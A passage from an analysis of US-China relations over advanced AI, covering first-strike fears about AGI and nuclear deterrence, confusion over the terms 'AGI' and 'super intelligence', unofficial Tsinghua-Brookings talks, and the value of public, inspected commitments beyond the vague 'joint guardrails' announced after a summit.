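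The consequences could be worse than wasted money. In the collection that includes Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival's AI was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong.

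Some misunderstandings are easier to fix because nobody gains from them. Jervis describes how Washington warned the American commander in Hawaii in November 1941 to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but the commander thought it meant sabotage. The terms "AGI" and "super intelligence" can cause the same kind of confusion, especially since Trump calls all AI "super intelligence". The Tsinghua centre and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and each side has published three studies of AI terms. Ball would like the two governments to exchange information on capabilities and tests as well.

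Even with agreed definitions, either government could still lie. One remedy Fearon mentions is for a leader to make a public commitment that would hurt them politically at home if they broke it. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after the November summit don't meet this standard yet, because they are too vague for anyone to show that he or Xi has broken them. A public limit on a named activity, checked by inspectors, would give each side better evidence of the other's intentions.
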